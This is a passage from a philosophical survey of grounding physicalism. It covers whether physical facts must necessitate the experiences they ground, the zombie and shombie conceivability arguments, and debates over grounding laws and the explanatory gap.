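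I doubt this would persuade someone who finds the lamps convincing, because we ordinarily separate what a person caused from the conditions in which he caused it. Hirèche suspects that this distinction depends on our interests, whereas grounding is not supposed to. But the fox example shows that an explanation can sound complete without citing a full ground, which removes much of the support for step 2. The necessitarian can therefore consistently resist the counterexample, provided she can give some account of what grounds T.

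Skiles has another counterexample that does not involve generalizations. The arrangement of a sandwich's parts grounds its existence. Suppose that someone gradually replaces the parts with duplicates, puts the old parts back together in their old arrangement, and then destroys the sandwich made of duplicates. If the original sandwich survived the replacements, it was the one destroyed, so it no longer exists even though its old parts have the arrangement that once grounded its existence. A necessitarian could add to the ground that the parts compose this particular sandwich, but then the sandwich would help ground its own existence. The example depends on contested views about which sandwich is the original, so a necessitarian has more ways to resist it than to resist the coin example.

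### Causation as a precedent

Philosophers once commonly held that a cause necessitates its effect. David Hume objected that we can always conceive of the cause without the effect. In 1971 Elizabeth Anscombe went further and argued that a cause need not necessitate its effect even given the laws of nature. In an example she takes from Richard Feynman, a Geiger counter near some radioactive material will set off a bomb if it registers a certain reading, and nothing settles in advance whether it will register that reading. If the bomb goes off, the explosion still has a cause.

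Skiles remarks that serious work on causation began when philosophers gave up its link to necessity, and expects the same of grounding. One quick argument for Entailment is that grounding is a way for some facts to determine others, and determining something means necessitating it. The comparison with causation undermines this, and even Trogdon, who defends Entailment, rejects the argument because causes determine their effects but presumably do not necessitate them.

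If grounds need not necessitate what they ground, though, it is less clear how grounding differs from causation, and Rosen's way of distinguishing materialists from dualists depends on that difference. Skiles suggests that a grounded fact is always less fundamental than its grounds, whereas an effect may be just as fundamental as its causes. He also notes that a contingentist can say that some grounds necessitate what they ground, while no causes necessitate their effects.

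Hirèche thinks the analogy with causation breaks down over regularity. Some causal laws may be approximate or involve chance, so it is not shocking if similar causes sometimes have different effects. It would be odder for grounding to be so irregular. Yet many pockets contain three copper coins and a steel one. So if the facts about a, b and c fully ground the generalization about one pocket, facts of the same type occur elsewhere in our own world where the corresponding generalization is false. A contingentist can fairly reply that the regularity returns once we hold the background conditions fixed, but this makes those conditions look much more like part of the ground.

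Richardson (2019) proposes that there are two kinds of grounding, one necessary and one contingent. If so, a physicalist who says that the physical facts ground experience also has to say which kind of grounding she means.

### An argument from the demand for explanation

A recent argument for weak grounding starts from metaphysical rationalism, the view that every fact has a ground if it makes sense to ask for one. Asking for a ground arguably makes no sense for some facts. For example, someone who asks why water contains hydrogen, as if it might not have, has not understood what water is. Shamik Dasgupta calls facts like these autonomous and all other facts substantive.

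A total ground is a full ground. Its total circumstances are the background conditions that are not part of the ground but enable it to ground its result, as oxygen enables a struck match to light. Grounding indeterminism is the view that a total ground may fail to guarantee its result even when all these conditions are in place. This claim is stronger than Skiles needs for the coins, because if T is a background condition, the three facts about copper do not necessitate the generalization alone but do so together with T.

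The argument for indeterminism has four premises.

1. Autonomous facts wholly ground every substantive fact.
2. All autonomous facts are necessary.
3. Some substantive facts are contingent.
4. If necessary facts wholly ground a contingent fact, then total grounds, even with their total circumstances, do not always necessitate what they ground.

Premise 4 relies on the principle that necessary facts necessitate only necessary facts. They could therefore necessitate a contingent fact only in combination with contingent circumstances, which would need grounds among the necessary facts too. Two contingent facts might each be the circumstance that allows the other to have a ground, so that either both obtain or neither does. But nothing would then explain why both obtain, and a rationalist can't accept that.

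Spinoza, a rationalist, denied premise 3 and concluded that nothing could have been otherwise. This is hard to reconcile with physics. The equations of general relativity, for example, have many solutions, which seem to describe different ways the universe could be. But philosophers who are not already rationalists will deny premise 1, so the argument gives them no evidence of weak grounding. One part of the case for indeterminism may still interest them. Physicists explain the readings of a detector by the Higgs bosons that produced them, although on standard interpretations of quantum mechanics the readings could have been different. If explanations like this can be complete, deRosset is wrong that a complete explanation has no possible exceptions.

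### From coins to brains

Even if Skiles is right about the coins, it does not follow that brain facts ground experiences without necessitating them. The generalization about Ben's pocket fails only in worlds where matter is arranged differently, such as those with a steel coin in the pocket. Skiles uses this point to answer an argument, adapted from Ross Cameron, that God should have nothing left to settle after fixing the fundamental facts. Skiles replies that contingentism is compatible with this, because any world where the generalization fails also differs from ours in its fundamental facts. A zombie world, by contrast, has all the same physical facts as ours. The coin case therefore does not count against □(P → Q), because P already includes the contents of every pocket and the claim "and that is all".

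A successful counterexample would refute Entailment as a general premise. Someone who argues that brain facts cannot fully ground pain because they do not necessitate it relies on that premise. If it fails for the coins in a pocket, she needs another reason to think that it holds for brains, perhaps one that concerns the nature of pain. Physicalists who believe in weak grounding also need a reason to think that it fails for brains, since the missing condition in the coin case is easy to identify and add.

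Hirèche thinks it may be possible to complete the physical facts in the same way, but that the missing fact might be a totality fact or the fact that nothing blocks the experience. The complaint about irregularity is also weaker here, because pockets with a steel coin in them are common, whereas nothing in our world resembles an alien property blocking experience.

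## How strong grounding rules out zombies, and why most nonreductive physicalists choose it

Most physicalists who appeal to grounding accept Entailment, usually as a standard assumption about the relation and not because of anything special about consciousness. Kroedel and Schulz (2015), in *Grounding mental causation*, are typical. They define their view as follows:

**Grounding Physicalism:** Necessarily, every instance of a mental property is grounded in some instance of a physical property.

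An instance of a property is a particular subject having that property at a particular time, such as Jane having a headache at noon. On this view, Jane has the headache because of certain neural activity in her brain at noon, where "because" expresses grounding, not causation.

The word "necessarily" is not redundant, even though grounds necessitate, because Entailment covers only worlds where Jane's neural activity occurs. It leaves open that in some other world a headache has no physical ground at all, perhaps because a ghost has it. Kroedel and Schulz want to exclude this, so their physicalism is a necessary truth if it is true at all. Many physicalists would not go so far, since they think physicalism is true of our world but could have been false. They can drop "necessarily" and still rule out zombies.

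### From grounding to the impossibility of zombies

Let B be a physical fact about Ann's brain and Q the fact that she is in pain. As before, P states all the physical truths about our world and adds "and that is all".

1. B fully grounds Q. (This is what grounding physicalism implies about Ann, if B is the right fact.)
2. A full ground necessitates what it grounds, so □(B → Q).
3. P includes every physical truth about our world, and B is one of them, so □(P → B).
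4. By steps 2 and 3, □(P → Q).
5. In a zombie world, P would be true and Q false. By step 4, there is no such world.

This derivation does not use the words "and that is all". Step 2 covers every world where B holds, whatever else that world contains, so Ann would be in pain even if B held in a world that also contained ectoplasm. If B is a fact about her brain alone, strong grounding therefore rules out more possibilities than the physicalist's formula □(P → Q) requires.

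Step 5 concerns only Ann, but a zombie could also be someone else who is physically just like her. To exclude such duplicates, the physicalist has to assume that if a brain state grounds pain in one person, it grounds pain in anyone who is in that state. Zach Blesi, writing on the Blog of the APA, finds this plausible. If C-fibres firing at 1.5 Hz ground Jones's pain, they should ground pain in any possible person whose C-fibres fire at that rate. The same assumption rules out a duplicate of Jones who feels pleasure instead.

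Someone who accepts strong grounding also accepts Chalmers's third premise, that physicalism is false if zombies are possible, at least as it applies to her own view. She must therefore deny either that zombies are conceivable or that whatever is conceivable is possible. The derivation leaves open which she should deny, because it concerns what is true in each possible world, not what anyone can deduce. Howell (2015) writes in *A Priori Physicalism* that physicalists generally agree that P entails every other truth but disagree about whether one can know this a priori. He thinks most probably say one cannot, though he finds this surprising. A grounding physicalist who agrees with them is a type-B materialist, who grants that zombies are conceivable but denies that they are possible.

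### What it offers a nonreductive physicalist

Nonreductive physicalists who relied on supervenience alone could say that no two worlds differ mentally without differing physically, but not why. Blesi calls the resulting connections "modal danglers". Each links a simple experience with a complicated physical state in every possible world, with nothing to explain the link. He thinks that this counts against the view for the same reason that basic psychophysical laws count against dualism. In 1989, Jaegwon Kim similarly doubted that anyone need take supervenience seriously if it were "an unexplainable fact that we must accept on faith". Terence Horgan concluded that physicalists need "superdupervenience", meaning supervenience that they can explain in terms acceptable to a materialist.

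Strong grounding would provide such an explanation. Two dot-matrix pictures with the same arrangement of dots cannot differ in symmetry, because that arrangement determines whether a picture is symmetrical. Similarly, if physical facts fully ground mental facts, and full grounds necessitate what they ground, then two worlds with the same physical facts and nothing added will have the same mental facts. Kovacs, in *The myth of the myth of supervenience*, describes an emerging consensus that supervenience itself explains nothing, and questions it. But anyone who shares Kim's complaint has a reason to prefer strong grounding to weak, because if brain states could ground pains without guaranteeing them, grounding would not explain why physically identical worlds must match mentally.

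However, this explains why pain accompanies a certain brain state in every world only by assuming that the brain state grounds pain. It leaves unexplained why that state grounds pain and not something else, and the physicalist may have to accept as many unexplained grounding connections as there were unexplained correlations.

Strong grounding also leaves room for multiple realizability. Suppose that octopuses have no C-fibres, and that when one is injured it goes into a quite different neural state, O. Suppose too that C-fibre stimulation grounds pain in us and O grounds pain in octopuses. Then:

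- Necessarily, anyone whose C-fibres are stimulated is in pain.
- Necessarily, anyone in state O is in pain.

Neither claim implies that whoever is in pain has stimulated C-fibres or is in state O, because a ground guarantees what it grounds but not the reverse. An identity theorist cannot replace grounding with identity in both claims, since pain cannot be identical with two different properties.

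Kroedel and Schulz build this flexibility into their definition of supervenience. For every mental property there is a family of physical properties such that, necessarily, someone has the mental property if and only if they have some member of the family. C-fibre stimulation and O would both belong to the family for pain.

They derive both halves of nonreductive physicalism from their definition. Supervenience follows from Entailment together with the word "necessarily". Nonreduction follows from the principle that grounding runs in only one direction, so a pain must be distinct from the brain event that grounds it. They concede that the pain could still be identical with some other physical event, but they consider this implausible.

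Nonreductive physicalists prefer grounding to bare supervenience mainly because of a problem about causation. Suppose that Ann's brain state is enough to make her pull her hand away from the hammer. If her pain is a distinct event, it seems either to do nothing or to be a superfluous second cause, as when two bullets strike a man at once and each would have killed him. Kroedel and Schulz reply that the pain causes the movement *because* the brain state that grounds it does. The movement then has two causes, but they are not independent, so this is either harmless overdetermination or not overdetermination at all. They do not claim that a pain shares every effect of its ground, or even that every mental event has physical effects. This is a reason to choose grounding, but perhaps not strong grounding. A physicalist who believes in weak grounding can also accept multiple realizability, and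 could probably adopt Kroedel and Schulz's principle about causes, since it does not mention necessity.

### Physicalists and dualists

Another reason to choose strong grounding is that it separates physicalism from a familiar kind of dualism. Rosen contrasts a materialist, who thinks that brain states necessitate pains, with a dualist, who thinks that they only cause pains according to contingent laws. If the grounding were weak, Ann's brain state could occur without pain, and a physicalist might seem to have nothing left to disagree with the dualist about.

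Leuenberger objects that the physicalist and the dualist can disagree without Entailment, though he notes that Rosen uses the contrast to illustrate Entailment, not to argue for it. Since physicalism is incompatible with dualism, grounding has to differ from producing or causing, but necessity is only one possible difference. Another is timing, since a ground might have to hold at the same time as what it grounds, while a cause comes before its effect. A third involves a restricted form of Entailment. Call a property alien if nothing in our world has it. Perhaps a ground necessitates what it grounds only in worlds without alien properties, and a cause does not necessitate its effect even there. Then in a world with no alien properties but different psychophysical laws, Ann's brain state could occur without pain if the dualist is right, but not if the physicalist is right.

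Timing does not distinguish every dualist from every physicalist, because a dualist can hold that brain states cause experiences instantaneously. Rosen discusses a case where necessity does not distinguish them either. He imagines a materialist who thinks that brain states and contingent psychophysical laws together ground experiences, and a dualist who thinks that brain states cause experiences instantaneously, according to exceptionless laws. On both views, the brain states and the laws together necessitate the experiences. Rosen still thinks the two disagree, because causation relates wholly distinct states of affairs and grounding does not. This supports Leuenberger's objection. A physicalist who can say that Ann's pain is not wholly distinct from the facts about Ann's brain already disagrees with the dualist, even if the physicalist doesn't think those facts guarantee the pain.

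Necessity also doesn't separate physicalists from dualists who accept that brain states necessitate experiences. In *Grounding physicalism and the knowledge argument*, Moran compares these dualists with G. E. Moore, who held that goodness is not a natural property even though two things with the same natural properties must be equally good. To distinguish their view from this kind of dualism, physicalists need to claim that experiences occur in virtue of physical facts. Moran argues that, on this claim, experiences are in the same position as chemical and biological facts, which we count as physical because more basic physical facts ground them.

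Of these reasons, then, only the explanation of supervenience clearly favors strong grounding over weak. The others favor grounding of either sort.

### What grounding adds to the type-B reply

If strong grounding implies □(P → Q), then the possibility of a zombie implies that the physical facts do not strongly ground experience, which is what a dualist will conclude. In *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers describes a common strategy against materialism, arguing first that "if P, then Q" is not a priori and then that it is not necessary. The physicalist cannot reply that it is necessary because physical facts strongly ground experience, since that grounding claim is what is in dispute. She needs an independent reason to deny that the conceivability of zombies shows that they are possible.

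If the causal argument gives a physicalist good reason to think that experiences are physical, and she has good reason to accept Entailment, she can conclude that zombies are impossible and that conceivability is misleading in this case. A dualist who also accepts Entailment can argue instead that zombies are possible because they are conceivable, and conclude that physicalism is false. Which of them is right depends on whether the case for physicalism is stronger than the case for trusting what we can conceive. Grounding does not settle that question, but it makes the physicalist's side easier to state.

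It does help with a related argument. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about color vision in a black-and-white room and then sees red for the first time. She seems to learn a new fact, which suggests that not all facts are physical. Type-B materialists who identify experiences with brain states usually reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Moran allows that the fact is new. Mary knew all the basic physical facts in her room, but not all the facts that they ground, and Moran counts these as physical too. Mary could not have deduced what seeing red is like, because she lacked the concept of that experience. Even with the concept, Moran thinks, she might also have needed to know the general principles that determine which physical facts ground which experiences. On the view that Moran develops, the basic physical facts may still necessitate the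 new fact. (Moran thinks that physicalists can also drop Entailment, and has argued elsewhere that they should do so in order to answer the zombie argument.)

Grounding also suggests that consciousness may not be the only case where deduction fails. Moran takes an example from Jonathan Schaffer. Most of us believe that two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom compose a further thing, a water molecule, but some philosophers accept the atoms and deny the molecule. Schaffer argues that even if these philosophers are wrong, they do not contradict themselves, so nobody could deduce the molecule from the atoms by reasoning alone. If he is right, it is less strange that nobody can deduce pain from neurons. The comparison may not reassure everyone, because a single principle about when things compose something would let us deduce both water molecules and pebbles from their parts, but it is hard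 to see how a single principle would let us deduce which neural states feel like pain and which feel like the taste of coffee.

In one respect, a physicalist who denies identity is worse off than other type-B materialists. David Papineau holds that once we accept that pain is a certain material state, we no more need to explain why than we need to explain why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. Blesi points out that a grounding physicalist cannot say this. She believes that pain and the brain state are distinct, so it is fair to ask her why one grounds the other. Blesi also regards the conceivability of zombies as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the nature of pain does not connect it with C-fibres in the way the grounding physicalist needs.

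### Shombies

If conceivability is a guide to possibility, it may support physicalism as well as dualism. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, makes this case with anti-zombies, the purely physical but conscious duplicates of us. They live in a world with all our physics and no nonphysical properties, and they have exactly the experiences that we have. Brown, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism*, calls very similar creatures shombies, which is the more convenient name. The argument copies Chalmers's:

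1. Shombies are conceivable.
2. If shombies are conceivable, then they are metaphysically possible.
3. If shombies are metaphysically possible, then consciousness is physical.

Frankish argues from the possibility of shombies to the truth of physicalism. In the shombie world, he reasons, the physical features are metaphysically sufficient for consciousness, so any world with the same physical features must have the same experiences. Our world has the same physical features, so they are sufficient for consciousness here too. Consciousness is therefore physical, and zombies are impossible.

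Frankish does not think this proves physicalism. If zombies and shombies are both conceivable, the inference from conceivability to possibility cannot be right in both cases, so it is unreliable. He compares the case to Stephen Yablo's argument about a god who exists necessarily. We seem able to conceive that such a god exists, and also that no such god exists. But a necessary being that exists in one possible world exists in all of them, so only one of these can be possible.

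The conflict between zombies and shombies depends on strong grounding, or on some other relation that guarantees experience. Frankish stipulates that experience in the shombie world supervenes metaphysically on the physical. If the physical facts there only weakly grounded experience, a world with the same physical facts could still lack experience, and zombies and shombies could both be possible.

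Chalmers objects to a similar argument, which starts from the claim that □(P → Q) is conceivable. This is a claim about all possible worlds, and he does not think that conceivability is a guide to truths of that kind. Frankish and Brown reply that they ask us to conceive only of a single world where consciousness is physical, and then argue for what follows about other worlds. Brown supposes that everything in the shombie world, including each experience, is identical with some physical property. Since identical things could not have been distinct, it follows that physics guarantees experience in every world physically like it.

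A nonreductive physicalist cannot use Brown's version, because she denies the identity. She can try to conceive of a world where physical facts fully ground experience, and then use Entailment to draw the conclusion about other worlds. This may satisfy someone who already accepts Entailment. But a critic could object that if necessitation is part of what grounding is, she has conceived of a claim about all possible worlds after all.

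Dualists can also deny that shombies are conceivable, as Chalmers does. Sepetyi (2019) develops this position in reply to Frankish in *Why Phenomenal Zombies Are Conceivable Whereas Anti-Zombies Are not*. People can easily think they have conceived of either creature, but only ideal conceivability matters, and if it implies possibility, at most one of the two can be ideally conceivable. Brown finds shombies conceivable and zombies not, but acknowledges that others find the reverse. He suspects that such judgments reveal more about our theoretical assumptions than about consciousness. If so, they give no independent support to either side, which is enough for a physicalist who only wants to resist the zombie argument.

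Cortesi (2026), in *The Conceivability Wars*, argues that the shombie argument is less evenly matched with the zombie argument than its defenders claim. They say they can grant the dualist's assumptions, but Cortesi thinks these include phenomenal essentialism, the thesis that someone who thinks of an experience by the way it feels is in a position to grasp what it essentially is. Chalmers seems to rely on something like this thesis when he holds that anything that feels like pain is pain.

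1. If shombies are ideally conceivable, and ideal conceivability implies possibility, then zombies are not ideally conceivable. A perfect reasoner could therefore deduce every experience from the physical facts.
2. In that case, each experience is nothing more than some of the entities that fundamental physics describes, or an arrangement of them.
3. By phenomenal essentialism, the essence of an experience is entirely a matter of how it feels.
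4. So the essence of some physical arrangement is entirely a matter of how it feels, and we can discover this by introspection.

Most physicalists would reject the conclusion. Cortesi cites David Lewis's remark that discoveries in neurophysiology cannot be so easy to make. Physicalists who think zombies are ideally inconceivable, including type-A and type-C physicalists, must therefore give up phenomenal essentialism. Cortesi considers this a serious drawback, since it means that an experience could be excruciating without necessarily being a real pain.

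A nonreductive physicalist can resist at step 2. Even if a perfect reasoner could deduce an experience from the physical facts, the experience might still be more than a physical arrangement. One can deduce that a set exists from the existence of its members, but the set is not any of its members. Cortesi restricts the conclusion to reductive physicalism for this sort of reason, and describes the nonreductive alternative as choosing "strong" over "weak" grounding. These terms come from Damian Aleksiev, who uses them differently from this report. Whether or not a ground necessitates what it grounds, he calls the grounding strong if what is grounded is something over and above its ground, and weak if it is not.

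The strong grounding physicalist who grants that zombies are conceivable avoids the argument at an even earlier step, because she denies that ideal conceivability implies possibility. She can say that zombies and shombies are both ideally conceivable but only shombies are possible. Cortesi leaves open whether this physicalist can also accept phenomenal essentialism. If she does, she has to explain how a brain state could guarantee something whose whole nature is to feel a certain way.

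## What could make brain facts guarantee experience

If Ann's brain state strongly grounds her pain, then she is in pain in every possible world where she has that brain state. An identity theorist can easily explain this, because she thinks the pain is the brain state. A nonreductive physicalist thinks the two are distinct, so she needs another explanation. She might appeal to the nature of pain, or to laws that connect brain states with experiences.

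### The nature of the grounded thing

Let B again be a physical fact about Ann's brain and Q the fact that she is in pain. If B grounds Q, we can ask why B grounds pain rather than pleasure or nothing at all. Karen Bennett and Louis deRosset think that B itself is the answer, because whatever grounds a fact also grounds the fact that it does so. Zach Blesi (also spelled Blaesi) argues on the Blog of the APA that this is unsatisfying. Suppose someone asks why Socrates' existence grounds the existence of the set whose only member is Socrates. The reply "Because Socrates exists" doesn't help, since they already knew that. A better reply describes what sets are like. Whenever a thing exists, its existence grounds the existence of the set containing only that thing.

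Kit Fine takes this to be the general pattern. In his metaphor, the grounded fact "points" to its grounds, not the other way around. Blesi adds that numbers ground the existence of sets just as people do, and that numbers and people have no shared nature that could explain this. So the explanation must come from the nature of sets.

If natures explain grounding, they could also explain why it is strong, because most philosophers agree with Trogdon that whatever belongs to a thing's nature is necessary. But a thing can point to its ground without its ground guaranteeing it. It is part of the nature of the set containing only Socrates that Socrates is its member, so the set could not have existed without him. That does not tell us whether he could have existed without the set. To rule this out, we need the further claim that sets in general exist whenever their members do. There are two corresponding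 claims about pain:

□(Q → some physical fact grounds Q)

□(B → Q)

The first rules out a ghost in pain, and the second rules out Ann's zombie twin. Fine has suggested something like the first, that it may be in the nature of each mental property to have some physical ground, without its nature specifying which. In *Grounding, Essence, and the Knowledge Argument*, Goff answers that we seem able to conceive of disembodied subjects. He adds that even if Fine is right, his suggestion does not explain why C-fibre stimulation grounds pain when most physical states do not. It also does not rule out zombies, since a zombie has no pain to ground.

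A physicalist who relies on natures therefore needs the nature of pain to specify which physical states are enough for it. But pain's nature seems to consist entirely in how it feels, and someone could know exactly how it feels without having heard of neurons. The nature of C-fibres does not help either. Rosen imagines a neuroscientist who knows everything about C-fibres but has never felt pain and knows nothing about it. It is hard to see why her understanding of what C-fibres are should be defective.

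Moran uses this to challenge grounding physicalism. If the nature of pain is just its feel, and every case of grounding depends on the natures of the properties involved, then brain states do not ground pain. The second assumption has some support. Audi observes that nothing could be red because it is loud, since the two properties are too different, whereas a maroon thing must be red. The obvious explanation is that the natures of maroon and red are connected, while those of red and loud are not. A physicalist who still holds that the nature of pain is just its feel needs another explanation of this difference.

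### Laws of grounding

Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, offers grounding laws as one possible answer. He argues that explanations have a source, a result, and a law or rule that links them. A rock breaks a window in accordance with laws of nature, and premises lead to a conclusion in accordance with rules of inference. In the same way, he thinks, a ground gives rise to what it grounds in accordance with a grounding law.

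Two hydrogen atoms have a mass of 1 dalton each and an oxygen atom has a mass of 16. We can work out that the molecule they compose has a mass of 18 only if we also know that masses add up, which Schaffer notes is true in Newtonian physics but not in special relativity. His toy model of pain has the same structure. In it, pain depends on three C-fibres, each of which fires with an intensity from 0 to 5, and the painfulness of the experience is the sum of the intensities. If the fibres fire at 1, 1 and 5, the pain is 7 out of 15. Without the rule, we couldn't work out from the three intensities how much it hurts.

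On Schaffer's view, a grounding law can connect the brain state B with Q without being a further ground, so B is still the full ground of Q and not just a partial one. He compares this with Lewis Carroll's puzzle about inference. If we had to add each rule of inference to our premises before using it, we would need another rule to get from the enlarged set of premises to the conclusion, and so on forever, so rules must connect premises to conclusions without being premises themselves.

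B guarantees Q only if the law could not have been different, since a contingent law would make the grounding weak. Schaffer makes the law necessary by holding that the metaphysically possible worlds are the logically possible worlds (those that can be described without contradiction) with the same grounding laws as ours. A zombie world is logically possible, but it violates our grounding laws, so it is not metaphysically possible.

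In *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?*, Rabin (2019) objects that what Schaffer calls logical possibility is what everyone else calls metaphysical possibility. He imagines a "wolf physicalist" who agrees with Chalmers that fundamental laws of nature link brain states to experiences, but calls a world metaphysically possible only if it has our laws of nature. The wolf physicalist can then say that zombies are metaphysically impossible, but he is a dualist who has redefined a term. Rabin suspects that Schaffer has done something similar. If Rabin is right, zombies are possible in the usual sense, and on Schaffer's view brain states only weakly ground experiences.

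Schaffer has a precedent, however. In *The Inconceivability Argument*, Cutter (2023) rejects physicalism but points out that most philosophers already accept necessary principles that one can deny without contradiction. For example, they think that, necessarily, if Confucius exists, so does the set containing only him, even though we can coherently conceive of a world without sets. This makes it less odd to suppose that a grounding law could be necessary without being a truth of logic, though it doesn't show that the laws linking brains to experiences are like the one for sets.

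A physicalist could try to find the necessity in the laws themselves. David Armstrong held that a law of nature is a relation between universals, which are properties that many things can share. A grounding law might likewise be a relation between the property of being in a certain brain state and the property of being in pain. This would explain why the law applies to everyone in that brain state and not just to Ann. But Armstrong thought his laws were contingent, and that a universal exists only if something has it. On that view, a world without pain lacks one of the universals that the law is supposed to relate. The physicalist would have to say that the universal of pain exists in every world, and that its relation to the brain state holds in all of them. If she adds that the relation holds because of what the two universals are, she is again explaining grounding by the natures of things.

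Moran suggests that physicalists could treat grounding laws as basic and define them partly by what they do. The law for pain would be whatever ensures that, in every possible world, anyone whose C-fibres are firing is in pain because of it. This is open to a complaint that David Lewis made about Armstrong. Lewis said that a relation cannot enter into necessary connections just by being called "necessitation", any more than a man can have mighty biceps just by being called "Armstrong". Moran accepts that if nothing does what the definition requires, there are no grounding laws, and a theory that includes them is false. The definition only specifies what the physicalist believes in, so she still has to argue that such laws exist, presumably from the overall merits of physicalism.

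### Moorean connections

Rosen describes a materialist who accepts that there is nothing more to the nature of pain than how it feels. She still holds that she is in pain because her C-fibres are firing, in the same sense that a thing is square because it is an equilateral rectangle. Rosen uses "Moorean" for necessary grounding connections like this one, which no essence explains. The name comes from Moore's view that goodness has no definition, but that things are good because of their other features. For example, an experience might be good because it is pleasant, even though being pleasant is not what it is to be good.

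Moran uses grounding laws to defend connections like these against the charge that they are arbitrary. The natures of the colors explain why a ball's being scarlet grounds its being red, whereas a law explains why the firing of Ann's C-fibres grounds her pain. Laws can also explain why only some properties ground others. Being loud does not ground being red, for example, because no law links them. And because laws are general, they explain why the same brain state does not ground pain in one person and pleasure in another. If the laws are also necessary, brain states strongly ground pains.

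This lets a physicalist agree with dualists about what pain is like in itself, which Moran sees as an advantage of the view. But the view also requires laws that nothing explains, and Blesi objects that these "metaphysical danglers" only replace unexplained supervenience. A single law covers all sets and their members, but different kinds of experience would need a whole range of laws. We could not know these laws a priori, and Blesi thinks it is unclear whether we could discover them by observation.

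Moran replies that some facts may not be the kind of thing that has a ground. Those who explain grounding by essence say this about essences. For example, it seems confused to ask why a party is the kind of thing that exists when people are revelling. Moran thinks this view is just as plausible for grounding laws. But someone who asked why C-fibres hurt instead of tickling would not seem confused, even if she knew exactly what pain is.

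### Whether the gap is an ordinary one

Schaffer's more ambitious reply is that gaps of this kind are everywhere, including in chemistry. Philosophers usually say that once you know that two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom have bonded in a certain way, it is obvious that there is a water molecule, but that it is never obvious that a brain state comes with pain. Schaffer denies that the first case is any more transparent than the second.

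Part of Schaffer's case, which Moran borrows, is that mereological nihilists do not contradict themselves when they accept that the atoms exist but deny that the molecule does. Even if the atoms compose something, it does not follow that they compose a water molecule. Schaffer describes a view he calls zeroism, on which composite things exist but have no mass, location or effects. The view is strange but consistent, and it even agrees with Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, since both sides would be zero for a composite thing. He says that, as far as logic is concerned, the atoms could compose a cabbage.

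Knowing what the word "molecule" means tells us what something has to be like to count as a molecule, but not whether there are any. Seeing the atoms wouldn't tell us either. Chalmers imagines a device called a cosmoscope, which would show us everything that happens in the world at any scale. But Schaffer points out that composition has no visible sign, so the atoms would look the same through a cosmoscope whether or not they composed a molecule.

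Schaffer then draws a parallel with the zombie argument. Chalmers says that if a wombat has two offspring in our world, we cannot conceive of a physical duplicate of our world in which it does not have two. Schaffer thinks we can, by imagining a "dead world" in which all the particles are in place but nothing else exists. This world would be physically identical to ours but contain no organisms. If the conceivability of zombies refutes physicalism about the mind, then the conceivability of a dead world should refute physicalism about life, and hardly anyone believes that it does. Schaffer says that in both cases, the world we conceive of breaks the grounding laws that hold in our world.

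Rabin grants nearly all of this but argues that there is still a special gap for consciousness. Suppose we can't deduce from physics that there are koalas, because we can't rule out nihilism. A perfect reasoner who knew where all the particles were could still deduce that some are *arranged koala-wise*, meaning that they would compose a koala if things like that composed anything. But she could not tell whether the particles were arranged in a way that would produce consciousness if anything did.

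Composition may be the wrong model for consciousness, since a pain does not have neurons as parts the way a koala has cells. Rabin therefore restates the point in terms of grounding. Even if we cannot rule out that nothing grounds anything, we can deduce from physics that the world is arranged *as if* there were koalas, but we cannot deduce that it is arranged as if there were experiences. He concludes that the zombie argument can start from this gap instead, and that there is no parallel argument about koalas.

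Rabin seems to be right that the two cases differ. Anyone who has the concept of a koala knows roughly how particles would have to be arranged for there to be one, but having the concept of pain does not give us this kind of knowledge. Rabin admits that some philosophers doubt whether we can deduce even facts about arrangement from physics, but they were probably not worried by the original gap. Schaffer can still say that he never claimed the cases were alike in every way, and his argument still shows that a failure of deduction does not by itself refute a grounding claim. But it no longer shows that the failure is of the same kind in both cases, so a physicalist needs a separate explanation of why consciousness is different.

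Rabin also worries that if a ground need not be intelligibly connected to what it grounds, then anything could ground anything. He imagines "peanutists", who believe that the only fundamental thing is a peanut in his pantry, and that the peanut's states ground everything else through suitable laws. Schaffer agrees that grounding laws must be constrained, and suggests looking for the simplest and strongest overall system, as we do with laws of nature. That would presumably exclude peanutism, since its laws would have to contain all the complexity of the world. It is less clear how well laws linking particular neural states to particular feelings would do by the same standard.

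### Blesi's dilemma

Grounding physicalists want experience to depend on the brain, but they don't want to identify experiences with physical or functional states. Blesi argues that they can't then explain why experience depends on the brain.

1. If brain states ground experiences, something should explain why particular brain states ground particular experiences.
2. Only the nature of experience could explain this.
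3. Nothing that we can tell about the nature of experience from having it or reflecting on it explains this.
4. If scientists discovered that experience had a hidden nature that explained it, they would have discovered a reductive account of experience.

So the physicalist must either leave the connection unexplained or become a reductionist. Blesi supports step 4 with the example of jade. Chemists discovered that some jade is jadeite and some is nephrite. We could conclude that being jade just is being one or the other, or that it is having some property that plays a certain role. Either way, we have said what jade is in other terms. We seem able to know a priori about cases where a thing's nature mentions its grounds without defining it, such as red and scarlet.

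In her *Comment on “Grounding, Physicalism, and the Explanatory Gap”* on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Janet Levin replies that identity theorists face the same gap. Blesi had allowed them to say, with Papineau, that identities need no explanation. But someone looking at a scan of their own C-fibres while in pain might still wonder how *that* could be *this*, in a way that they would not wonder how water could be H2O. Levin attributes this to the concepts we use to think about our experiences. We acquire these concepts by introspection and use them to pick out a feeling as "that one", so they have no conceptual links to any physical description. This would explain why the puzzle arises whether we claim that brain states ground experiences or are identical with them.

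Levin's suggestion explains why consciousness should be different from koalas, which Schaffer's argument did not. It explains why we find the connection between brain and pain mysterious even if that connection is necessary, but not what makes it necessary. The identity theorist already has an answer to that, but the grounding physicalist does not.

Gene Witmer replies to step 4 in *Comment on “Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap”*, on the Blog of the APA. In his example, Amy buys Basil a meal, which makes him very happy, and scientists discover that happiness is the firing of "h-fibres". Amy's act is then good, at least to some extent, because it increased the firing of h-fibres. It may be part of the nature of goodness that any act that increases this firing is to some extent good. We could learn this only with the help of neuroscience, but it does not define goodness in nonmoral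 terms, since there may be many other ways for an act to be good. So an empirical discovery about a thing's nature need not be reductive.

Witmer's example refutes the general claim that such discoveries always bring reduction with them. But it works because we already knew, without any neuroscience, that making people happy is good, so the scientists only had to discover what happiness is. Pain does not seem to have a counterpart to happiness, something that we know from reflection to be enough for pain and that could turn out to be a brain state. Witmer acknowledges that his example does not show how to close the gap for consciousness. He also doubts that a grounding physicalist has any good reason to avoid reduction, since the way pain feels might itself be a physical property.

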